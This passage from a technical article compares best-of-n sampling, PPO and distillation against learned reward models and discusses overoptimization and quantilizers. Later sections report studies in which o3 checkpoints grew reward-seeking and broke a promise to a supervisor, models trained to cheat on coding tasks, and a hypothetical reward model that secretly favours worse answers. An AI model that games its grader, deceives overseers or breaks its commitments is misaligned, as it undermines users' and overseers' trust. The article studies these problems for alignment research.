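where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, this needs only one reward model.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty with a 3B Llama model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

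| Questions | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, selecting the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model at all. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was unreliable on these harder questions, so adding its scores made the selection worse.

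Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 answers to a long, incorrect solution that did not follow the required format. The penalty moved that solution to 996th place and moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. Favoring familiar formats is useful for mathematics problems with a fixed answer style, but might help less with open-ended writing.

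The predictor has to be imperfect for the method to work. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but were worse at flagging unusual answers, and accuracy at n = 512 fell from around 82% to around 80%. The choice of representation mattered more than predictor size. When the predictor was trained to reproduce a random network's representations instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%.

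Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers, but no true quality scores. Choosing $w$ does require some of those scores, although a wide range of values worked well on GSM8K. The penalty also lowers the scores of unusual answers whether they exploit the reward model or are exceptionally good, and it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes on familiar answers.

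## What does each method cost, and can the gain from best-of-n be trained in?

With WebGPT's settings, after a few thousand questions, generating the extra answers for best-of-64 would have taken more compute than PPO's whole training run, although PPO's answers were never as good. Researchers have since tried to get the quality of best-of-n while generating only one answer per question. They train a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects, which they call distillation.

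### The break-even point in WebGPT

Both methods depend on the same human data and differ only in compute. At the average times Nakano and colleagues give, the demonstrations and comparisons took about 5,100 hours of work.

The 175B PPO run took 1,179,648 steps (256 parallel browsing environments × 256 steps × 18 iterations). Best-of-64 needs 63 more browsing sessions per question than a policy that answers once. If a session lasts $L$ steps, the extra sampling overtakes PPO's after

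$$\frac{1{,}179{,}648}{63\,L} \text{ questions},$$

or about 370 questions at 50 steps per session.

PPO also has to update its networks. Suppose a training pass, forward and backward, takes three times as much compute as a forward pass. Each sampled step then requires one forward pass to generate it, one through the reference policy for the KL penalty, one through the value function, and the equivalent of three each to train the policy and the value function. That is equivalent to nine forward passes instead of one, which moves the break-even point to about 3,400 questions.

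These figures compare PPO with a method that gave better answers. By the earlier estimate, PPO's 58% win rate is about what best-of-4 would achieve, and best-of-4 needs only three extra sessions per question. The last column of the table compares PPO with best-of-4.

| Assumed steps per session | Break-even with best-of-64, sampling only | Break-even with best-of-64, including updates | Break-even with best-of-4, including updates |
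|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 940 questions | 8,400 | 177,000 |
| 50 | 370 | 3,400 | 71,000 |
| 100 | 190 | 1,700 | 35,000 |

The calculation assumes that every step takes the same amount of compute, that the value function is as large as the policy, and that scoring finished answers takes almost no compute. It also includes only the final PPO run. Adding ten tuning runs of the same size would multiply the values in the second and third break-even columns by eleven.

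A popular service would quickly pass any of these numbers. At a million questions and 50 steps per session, best-of-64's extra sampling would cost about 300 times as much as the PPO run. But the extra money would buy better answers, because PPO as trained in WebGPT couldn't match best-of-64's 68% win rate.

### A larger model or more samples?

Extra compute per question can also be used to run a larger model instead of drawing more samples. Nakano and colleagues varied model size and n together and scored the answers with their validation reward model. They concluded that some best-of-n sampling is generally worth the compute, "but not too much". The three systems they chose for the main evaluations (760M with n = 4, 13B with n = 16 and 175B with n = 64) each had the best score for its compute budget.

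If compute is proportional to parameters times samples, the 13B best-of-16 system uses slightly more than the 175B model does for one answer (208 units against 175). To have been an efficient choice, it must have scored higher than that single answer.

Diminishing returns probably explain why the useful n is limited. By a rough calculation, if scores follow a bell curve and best-of-64 gains 0.75 points in total, going from one sample to two adds 0.18 points, while going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.09. Doubling the policy's parameters also raised its score by about 0.09 points, so that last doubling of samples helps about as much as doubling the model's size. Smaller models probably reach this point sooner, because their reward models are also smaller and less accurate.

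Beyond that, best-of-n soon becomes impractical. At 50 steps per session, a single answer at a KL divergence of 10 nats would require about 60,000 samples, or three million steps, more than twice as many as WebGPT's entire PPO run.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to train in the gain is to fine-tune the model on the answers that best-of-n selects, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly.

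Fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n can be a slow way to learn in practice. Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved on the reference policy with n = 8. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, trained a small model to write positive film reviews and found that this method couldn't combine high reward with low KL divergence. One reason is that it throws away the other n − 1 answers, which show what to avoid.

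### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring of the n answers. Write $y_b$ for the best answer and $y_w$ for the worst. The loss for one prompt is

$$-\alpha \log \pi(y_b) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - c_n\right)^2.$$

The part weighted by $\alpha$ is ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer. The squared part measures how much more the new policy favors the best answer over the worst than the reference policy does, and pulls that margin toward a target, $c_n$.

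The target follows from the formula for best-of-n. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, so its margin between two answers is $(n-1)(\log u_b - \log u_w)$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$ for the best of n answers and $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$ for the worst. Subtracting gives

$$c_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

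For n = 8, the target margin is 18.15 nats. If training has produced a margin of 12, the squared term is about 38 and minimizing it widens the margin, whereas at a margin of 25 minimizing it narrows the margin. The choice of n determines the target, so there is no KL coefficient to tune.

Used alone, the squared part can be satisfied even when the model becomes less likely to write the best answer. For example, lowering the log-probability of the best answer by 5 and that of the worst by 23.15 meets the target exactly. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Fine-tuning on the best answer as well prevents this. They set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which made the two parts contribute about equally.

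On a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, single answers from the BoNBoN policy beat the reference policy's about 85% of the time. Best-of-n wins $n/(n+1)$ of its comparisons with the reference policy, so true best-of-8 would win 89% of the time, and the trained model's single answers did nearly as well as best-of-6. The same reward model ranked the training answers and judged the results, so the 85% measures how well the model learned to imitate the selection, but not whether people would prefer its answers.

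### Distilling in small steps

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation can at most match best-of-n from the original model. Going further requires repeated rounds. Taking the best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. Sixteen perfect rounds of best-of-2 would therefore match best-of-65,536, at a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model, without drawing more than a few samples per prompt in any round.

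Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, built a training method at Google DeepMind on this idea. Their practical version, J-BOND, draws two answers from an "anchor" policy and one from the policy in training. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own recent weights, so the target keeps advancing. Each update combines two signals:

- Supervised training on the better of the anchor's two answers makes the policy more likely to write what best-of-2 would return.
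- A reinforcement learning update penalizes the policy's own answer by $\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and otherwise leaves its reward at zero. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\log 2$, exactly the value that the best-of-n formula assigns to the 50th percentile.

Sessa and colleagues combine a supervised signal with a reinforcement learning signal because the first alone can leave the policy spread over too many answers, and the second alone can make it collapse onto a few. In summarization tests, distilling a fixed best-of-4, 8 or 16 stopped improving the reward early, while repeated rounds of distillation kept raising it. On a 7B Gemma model, J-BOND achieved more reward for its KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train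 the Gemma 1.1 chat models.

Distilling best-of-n into the policy saves compute at sampling time but also removes a safeguard. The compute needed for sampling keeps ordinary best-of-n close to the reference policy, whereas repeated distillation can move the policy as far from it as PPO can. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their reward is more resistant to reward hacking because it depends only on rankings and gives little credit for moving from a good answer to an exceptional one. Their reward curves can't confirm this, because the scores come from the same reward model used in training.

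Amini and colleagues use only the reinforcement learning part, and train it with PPO. In the film-review task, they plotted win rate and reward against KL divergence. Their method produced half of the best trade-offs among the trained models in each plot, but true best-of-n did better. BoNBoN produced only 4% and 7%, much weaker results than in Gui and colleagues' own experiments, so no distillation method is clearly best across tasks.

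Repeated distillation also needs new samples in every round. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, say that training this way takes a prohibitive amount of computation. They prove that endless rounds of best-of-n lead to a policy that gives only top-scoring answers, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time by the reward model's scores. Mixing some of the reference policy back in at each round makes the process settle earlier. Their algorithm approximates this end point more directly, and they report results that match or beat J-BOND's with less sampling.

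### When does training beat selection?

Distillation assumes that a model can learn to produce the answers a reward model would pick. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) studies this assumption in a simplified setting where answers are bit strings, each either right or wrong. It compares fine-tuning on $m$ correct answers with training a reward model on $m$ labeled answers from the base model and then using best-of-n.

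If the model class contains the correct rule and the training answers follow it exactly, fine-tuning has a better guarantee than best-of-n. Its error is at most proportional to $\log(T)/m$ for answers of length $T$ and $m$ training examples. When only the final token counts, as in a math problem with one final answer, the bound for best-of-n grows in proportion to $T$, and in some cases the true error does too. To keep the same bound as answers grow from 100 to 1,000 tokens, best-of-n would need about ten times as many examples, while fine-tuning would need only 1.5 times as many.

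Best-of-n also depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives a correct answer. Reducing the minimum coverage from 10% to 1% makes the error bound for best-of-n about ten times as large.

The advantage can reverse when those ideal conditions fail. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case where the model class doesn't contain the exact rule, but does contain a model that always gets the final token right. Fine-tuning still produces a model that is always wrong. The model learns to continue correct text but has to continue its own mistakes when it answers, and fine-tuning gives every token equal weight although only the last one matters. Best-of-n can still do reasonably well in such cases if coverage is good and some reward model in the class is accurate.

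In another case, the class does contain the rule, but the training answers don't follow it exactly. Fine-tuning can then need examples in proportion to the answer's length, while best-of-n does not. Winners from a language model's own samples are probably closer to this case than to the ideal one, since they reach good answers in many different ways. That may help explain why plain fine-tuning on winners did poorly in Gui and colleagues' experiments. However, the theorems describe worst cases for bit strings and don't cover repeated distillation.

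### What reinforcement learning adds

A developer could also train a policy directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model. DPO, the best-known method of this kind, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why using a reward model so often works better, even though the reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it was trained on. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training is perfect.

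The experiments still show a difference. In a method close to BoNBoN's, a reward model ranked 25 Reddit summaries per prompt, and DPO then trained the policy on the top and bottom samples. The reward model and the ordinary DPO policy learned from the same human comparisons. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
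|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on best and worst of 25, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on best and worst of 25, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer comparisons. Training against the reward model then limits the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

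*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the extra round of training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the goal was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the extra round didn't help. Both results fit the explanation, though they come from small models and variations on one task.

If the explanation is right, training a model to reproduce the gain from best-of-n should work best where people can recognize a good answer much more easily than the model can write one. WebGPT's questions seem to fit, so its weak PPO result would need another cause, such as the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers.

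### Combining selection and training since 2025

Recent systems often use selection to produce training data. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice agent that can't use best-of-n in live calls, because it would have to finish every candidate before speaking. Instead, a learned value model finds the agent's weakest turns in real conversations and scores newly sampled alternatives. DPO then trains the agent on the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. The study also tests GRPO and fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring candidates.

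Reasoning models combine the methods too. Somerstep and colleagues describe best-of-n as a crucial ingredient of DeepSeek's models, which also use GRPO. But much of the training for mathematics and programming uses a program, rather than a learned reward model, to check the result. A program that compares answers with a known solution doesn't give higher scores to long or impressive-looking text, although a model may still exploit gaps in weak tests. Success with such rewards is therefore poor evidence about how hard a developer can optimize against a learned reward model.

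A checker that needs the known solution works during training but not on a user's new problem, so either the gain from best-of-n must be trained into the model or a learned reward model must select the answer. Code with tests and computer-checked proofs are exceptions because a program can check new answers too.

Distillation can also perform worse than selection. *FASTER* (2026) studies policies that choose actions by gradually removing noise. It found that distilling the best-of-n choice did substantially worse than its own method, which selects among the random starting points. The paper attributes this to a scoring function that kept changing during training, which changed the choices the policy was trained to imitate. Distillation against a fixed reward model avoids that problem, but retraining the reward model between rounds could bring it back.

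Nakano and colleagues proposed another option, which is to keep using best-of-n when answering and train the model for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a supervised version that applies the training loss to the answer best-of-n selects, treating expert answers as positive examples and the selected answers as negative ones. As n grows, the model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones.

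## What does the comparison show about optimization pressure on learned rewards?

"Optimization pressure" often means how hard a method pushes toward high scores. We could measure it by the number of samples or training steps, by KL divergence, or by the proxy reward a method reaches. In WebGPT, best-of-64 and PPO used the same reward model, but it isn't obvious which optimized it harder. PPO moved almost four times as far from the reference policy in KL divergence, yet best-of-64 produced the larger improvement.

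### Three measures of pressure

The number of samples is a good measure of optimization pressure in best-of-n. With 64 samples, the winner's score is on average at the 98.5th percentile of the reference policy's answers, whatever the reward model. The number of training steps is a worse measure for reinforcement learning, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size. It can also differ between policies in PPO. Gao and colleagues found that after the same number of steps, their 6B policy had moved less far from its reference than their 1.2B policy had. There is also no natural way to convert between 64 samples for one question and 1.2 million training steps that affect every question.

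KL divergence at least applies to both methods, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare them, for two reasons. First, a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward. Suppose that at 17 points in its answer about bad words, the reference policy is equally likely to write "bad word" or "swear word", and a new policy always writes "swear word". Each choice adds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for a total of 11.8 nats. That is about as far as WebGPT's PPO policy moved, but the new policy's answers are no better or worse than the reference policy's.

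The other reason is that a small, targeted change can matter a great deal. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about mixing cleaning products, and the reference policy gives a dangerous answer to it 1% of the time. A new policy that always gives the dangerous answer but is otherwise identical has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats on that question and zero on the rest. The average is 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of the KL divergence for best-of-4.

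Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning because both methods directly raise it. At equal proxy reward, the two methods gave similar quality in Stiennon and colleagues' human evaluations. Quality was also roughly similar in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although PPO lagged at first.

Proxy reward can still be misleading within a single method. At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised PPO's proxy reward but not its gold reward, so two PPO runs can have the same proxy reward and different true quality. Across penalty strengths, KL divergence predicted the gold reward better than proxy reward did, which makes it the better measure for tuning PPO, though not for comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling.

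Comparing results across reward models also requires a common scale. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labels that recorded only which answer had the higher gold score, not by how much, and this distorted the size of the proxies' score differences. After the experiments, they rescaled each proxy's scores to fit labels that reflected the gold model's confidence. Without such rescaling, a proxy reward of 1.0 from one reward model could represent more optimization than 1.0 from another.

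Gao and colleagues use the gap between proxy and gold reward to gauge how much damage the optimization has done, which none of the three measures shows. The gap is a sign of how far a policy has exploited the proxy's errors. Measuring it requires a trusted judge of quality, and a developer who had a cheap one could optimize against it directly.

### The case for best-of-n as the safer method

One argument for best-of-n is that it returns only answers that the reference policy could already have written, and limits how much more common any of them can become. Let $c(y)$ be the harm done by answer $y$, which is never negative. Best-of-n can return $y$ only if at least one of the n samples is $y$, so its probability of doing so is at most $n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Summing over all answers gives

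$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[c(y)] \;\le\; n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c(y)].$$

The limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure, no matter how bad the reward model is. If the reference policy gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-64 gives one at most about once in 1,560.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on the largest probability ratio, because it restricts only the average log of the ratio. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats, but another policy with the same KL divergence could give the disastrous answer to about a third of all questions.

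This reasoning is the basis of the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Gao and colleagues cite among general approaches to reducing overoptimization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options that we consider fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by score, whereas a maximizer picks the highest-scoring option. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm rises by at most that factor.

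With $q = 1/64$, a quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-64, but its answers are on average at the 99.2nd percentile rather than the 98.5th. No policy with that cap can average higher, since the quantilizer makes the top answers exactly 64 times as likely and never returns the others. Sriraman and Block's method of picking at random from the top $1/M$ of scores is close to a quantilizer.

The cap is useful only against harms that are rare under the reference policy. If one answer in 20 misrepresents a source, and the reward model always scores those answers highest, best-of-64 will return one 96% of the time. The cap also weakens as n grows. At n = 60,000, the once-in-100,000 disaster could occur in up to 45% of answers.

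Best-of-n is also easy to undo. If a developer finds that the reward model favors fake citations, they can fix the selection step immediately by replacing the reward model, or return to the reference policy by turning best-of-n off. PPO trains the preference for fake citations into the policy's weights, so the developer has to retrain the policy or go back to an earlier version. Distilling best-of-n into the policy removes this advantage.

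### Is it still safer at the same reward?

The main objection is that best-of-n may look safe only because it usually optimizes less. At the same proxy reward, the two methods do similar damage as measured by the gold model, and best-of-n also finds bad answers when given enough samples. On this view, a developer who wants safety should set a modest reward target, which either method could reach.

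One argument for best-of-n is that it stays much closer to the reference policy than PPO does at the same proxy reward. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, which would make the difference larger than in a typical system. But even in their runs with a penalty, PPO needed considerably more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward.

Whether that extra distance matters depends on what the gold reward leaves out. The reward model learns to predict the labeler's choice, which is itself a stand-in for what a group of careful people would conclude with unlimited time to study the answer. Gao and colleagues' gold model takes the labeler's place, so their experiment can't detect an answer that would fool the labeler but not the careful group. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping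 a ball.

PPO's extra KL divergence could come from a harmless habit, such as always writing "swear word", but it could also come from a more persuasive style that makes labelers less likely to notice mistakes. The gold-reward curves would look the same either way. To test this directly, researchers could match best-of-n and PPO by proxy reward, then have experts spend hours checking a sample of answers from each.

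The evidence therefore doesn't show that best-of-n does less damage for each point of reward. The stronger arguments for its safety are that it limits how common any answer can become and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### What training can teach a model

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so it also can't show how reinforcement learning would change them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the internal habits that produce a model's behavior. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that gets it selected. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was before training. Several patterns can lead to the same high-scoring answer. For example, a model might cite a good source to help the reader, or because it predicts that the reward model will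 score the citation highly. Best-of-n selects the answer regardless of which habit produced it, but training may strengthen one habit more than the other.

Training can also strengthen a trait that earns no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small artificial policy, a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, but some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. When the policy was trained with GRPO, the trait became more common if the correlation was positive and less common if it was negative. The changes matched the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success.

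The same thing happens to the answers that best-of-n returns. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, so if $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, the trait's frequency changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(z,\; n u^{n-1}\big),$$

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. For example, suppose that the share of answers with a boastful tone rises steadily from 0% at the lowest scores to 20% at the highest, and averages 10%. Best-of-64 returns a boastful answer 19.7% of the time. Larger values of n could never push this above 20%, because even the highest-scoring answers are boastful only a fifth of the time.

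In the artificial policy, a trait that no action displayed could never spread. A trained language model doesn't have this limit. Its weights affect its answers to every question, so a habit learned on one kind of task can appear on others where it was rare or absent.

### Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

The most worrying habit of this kind is reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behavior on what it infers its grader will reward. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing models' beliefs about their graders. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

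Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that described imaginary preferences. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's preferences, the model is following the grader over the user.

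The second party is necessary because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Models made inferences like this in early experiments that described only one party's preferences, so the test couldn't show which party they were trying to please. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt also works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested.

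The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), measures the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

Here $R_1$ is how often a model uses a feature when it believes the grader prefers that feature, and $R_2$ is how often it uses the feature when it believes the grader prefers the alternative. In both cases, the other party has the opposite preference.

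Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style choices: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at the first one. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law against one another in every possible pair, which took 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint.

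Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The differences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend.

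They then repeated the test with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
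|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. Learning that the grader valued honesty, however, made it mostly keep its promise. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure could conclude that the model was trustworthy, even though its honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.

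Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still favored the grader slightly. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average difference in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

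The result may not extend to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo 3 had less reinforcement learning, or less varied tasks, than o3. The documents in the o3 experiment also described an automatic code grader, which is quite different from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Nobody has shown that WebGPT's PPO policy was reward-seeking, and a GPT-3 model from 2021 probably had too little information about its own training to be reward-seeking.

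### Why variety in training might matter

Best-of-n treats every question separately, so a strategy that works on all questions has no advantage over one that works only on the current question. In reinforcement learning, the general strategy does have an advantage, because it can be reinforced on every kind of task. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task in equal amounts, and each kind has its own shortcut to a high score, each shortcut is reinforced in only 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it.

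*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare but can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be, and this relationship roughly follows a power law.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It tests the framework on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If that is right, broader training could make a model both more useful and less trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues add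 that broader training may not remove reward-seeking once it exists, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will keep scoring well.

### Best-of-n as a stand-in for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n is a reasonable, low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning for finding errors in a reward model, provided that the reference policy produces answers that expose those errors. An experimenter who samples 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of getting a particular kind of flawed answer at least once if it makes up one in 21,000 answers. The reward model's scores then show whether selection would favor that kind of answer.

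Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer flaws than best-of-n can, because it can reach them in stages. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with 20 impressive but irrelevant citations, and the reference policy almost never writes such answers. Answers with two of these citations may score slightly higher than answers with one. Once PPO has made two citations common, answers with three or four become common enough to sample and reinforce. With best-of-n, all 20 have to appear in a single sample from the reference policy. A reward model that passes a best-of-n test can therefore still fail under PPO, as happened with some of Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

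Best-of-n is also useful for testing what would happen if a reward model were deliberately misaligned. Suppose that a reward model learns to imitate a weak judge, but secretly breaks near-ties in favor of worse answers. We can write its score as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w - \varepsilon\, q,$$

where $w$ is the weak judge's score, $q$ is true quality and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the hidden preference. Assume that $w$ and $q$ follow bell curves with the same spread and have a correlation of 0.5. The table compares best-of-n under this reward model with best-of-n under an honest copy of the weak judge.

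| Hidden preference ε | Gain in the weak judge's score, as a share of the honest gain | Gain in true quality, as a share of the honest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 55% |
| 0.33 | 87% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | −100% |

A weak hidden preference is hard to detect from the weak judge's score. For small $\varepsilon$, the loss in the judge's score is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the loss in true quality is proportional to $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, almost a fifth of the improvement in quality is lost, but the judge's score falls by only half a percent. These shares are the same at every n, so the absolute loss grows with n. If $\varepsilon$ is above a third, more samples make the answers worse from the start, and the developer would do better not to use the reward model.

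This calculation assumes a value for $\varepsilon$. In a real reward model, the hidden preference would have to survive training to match the weak judge, which would penalize every disagreement large enough to affect a label. Best-of-n can't show how much of the preference would remain. To find out, an experimenter has to start with a misaligned reward model, train it to imitate the judge, and measure $\varepsilon$ afterward.
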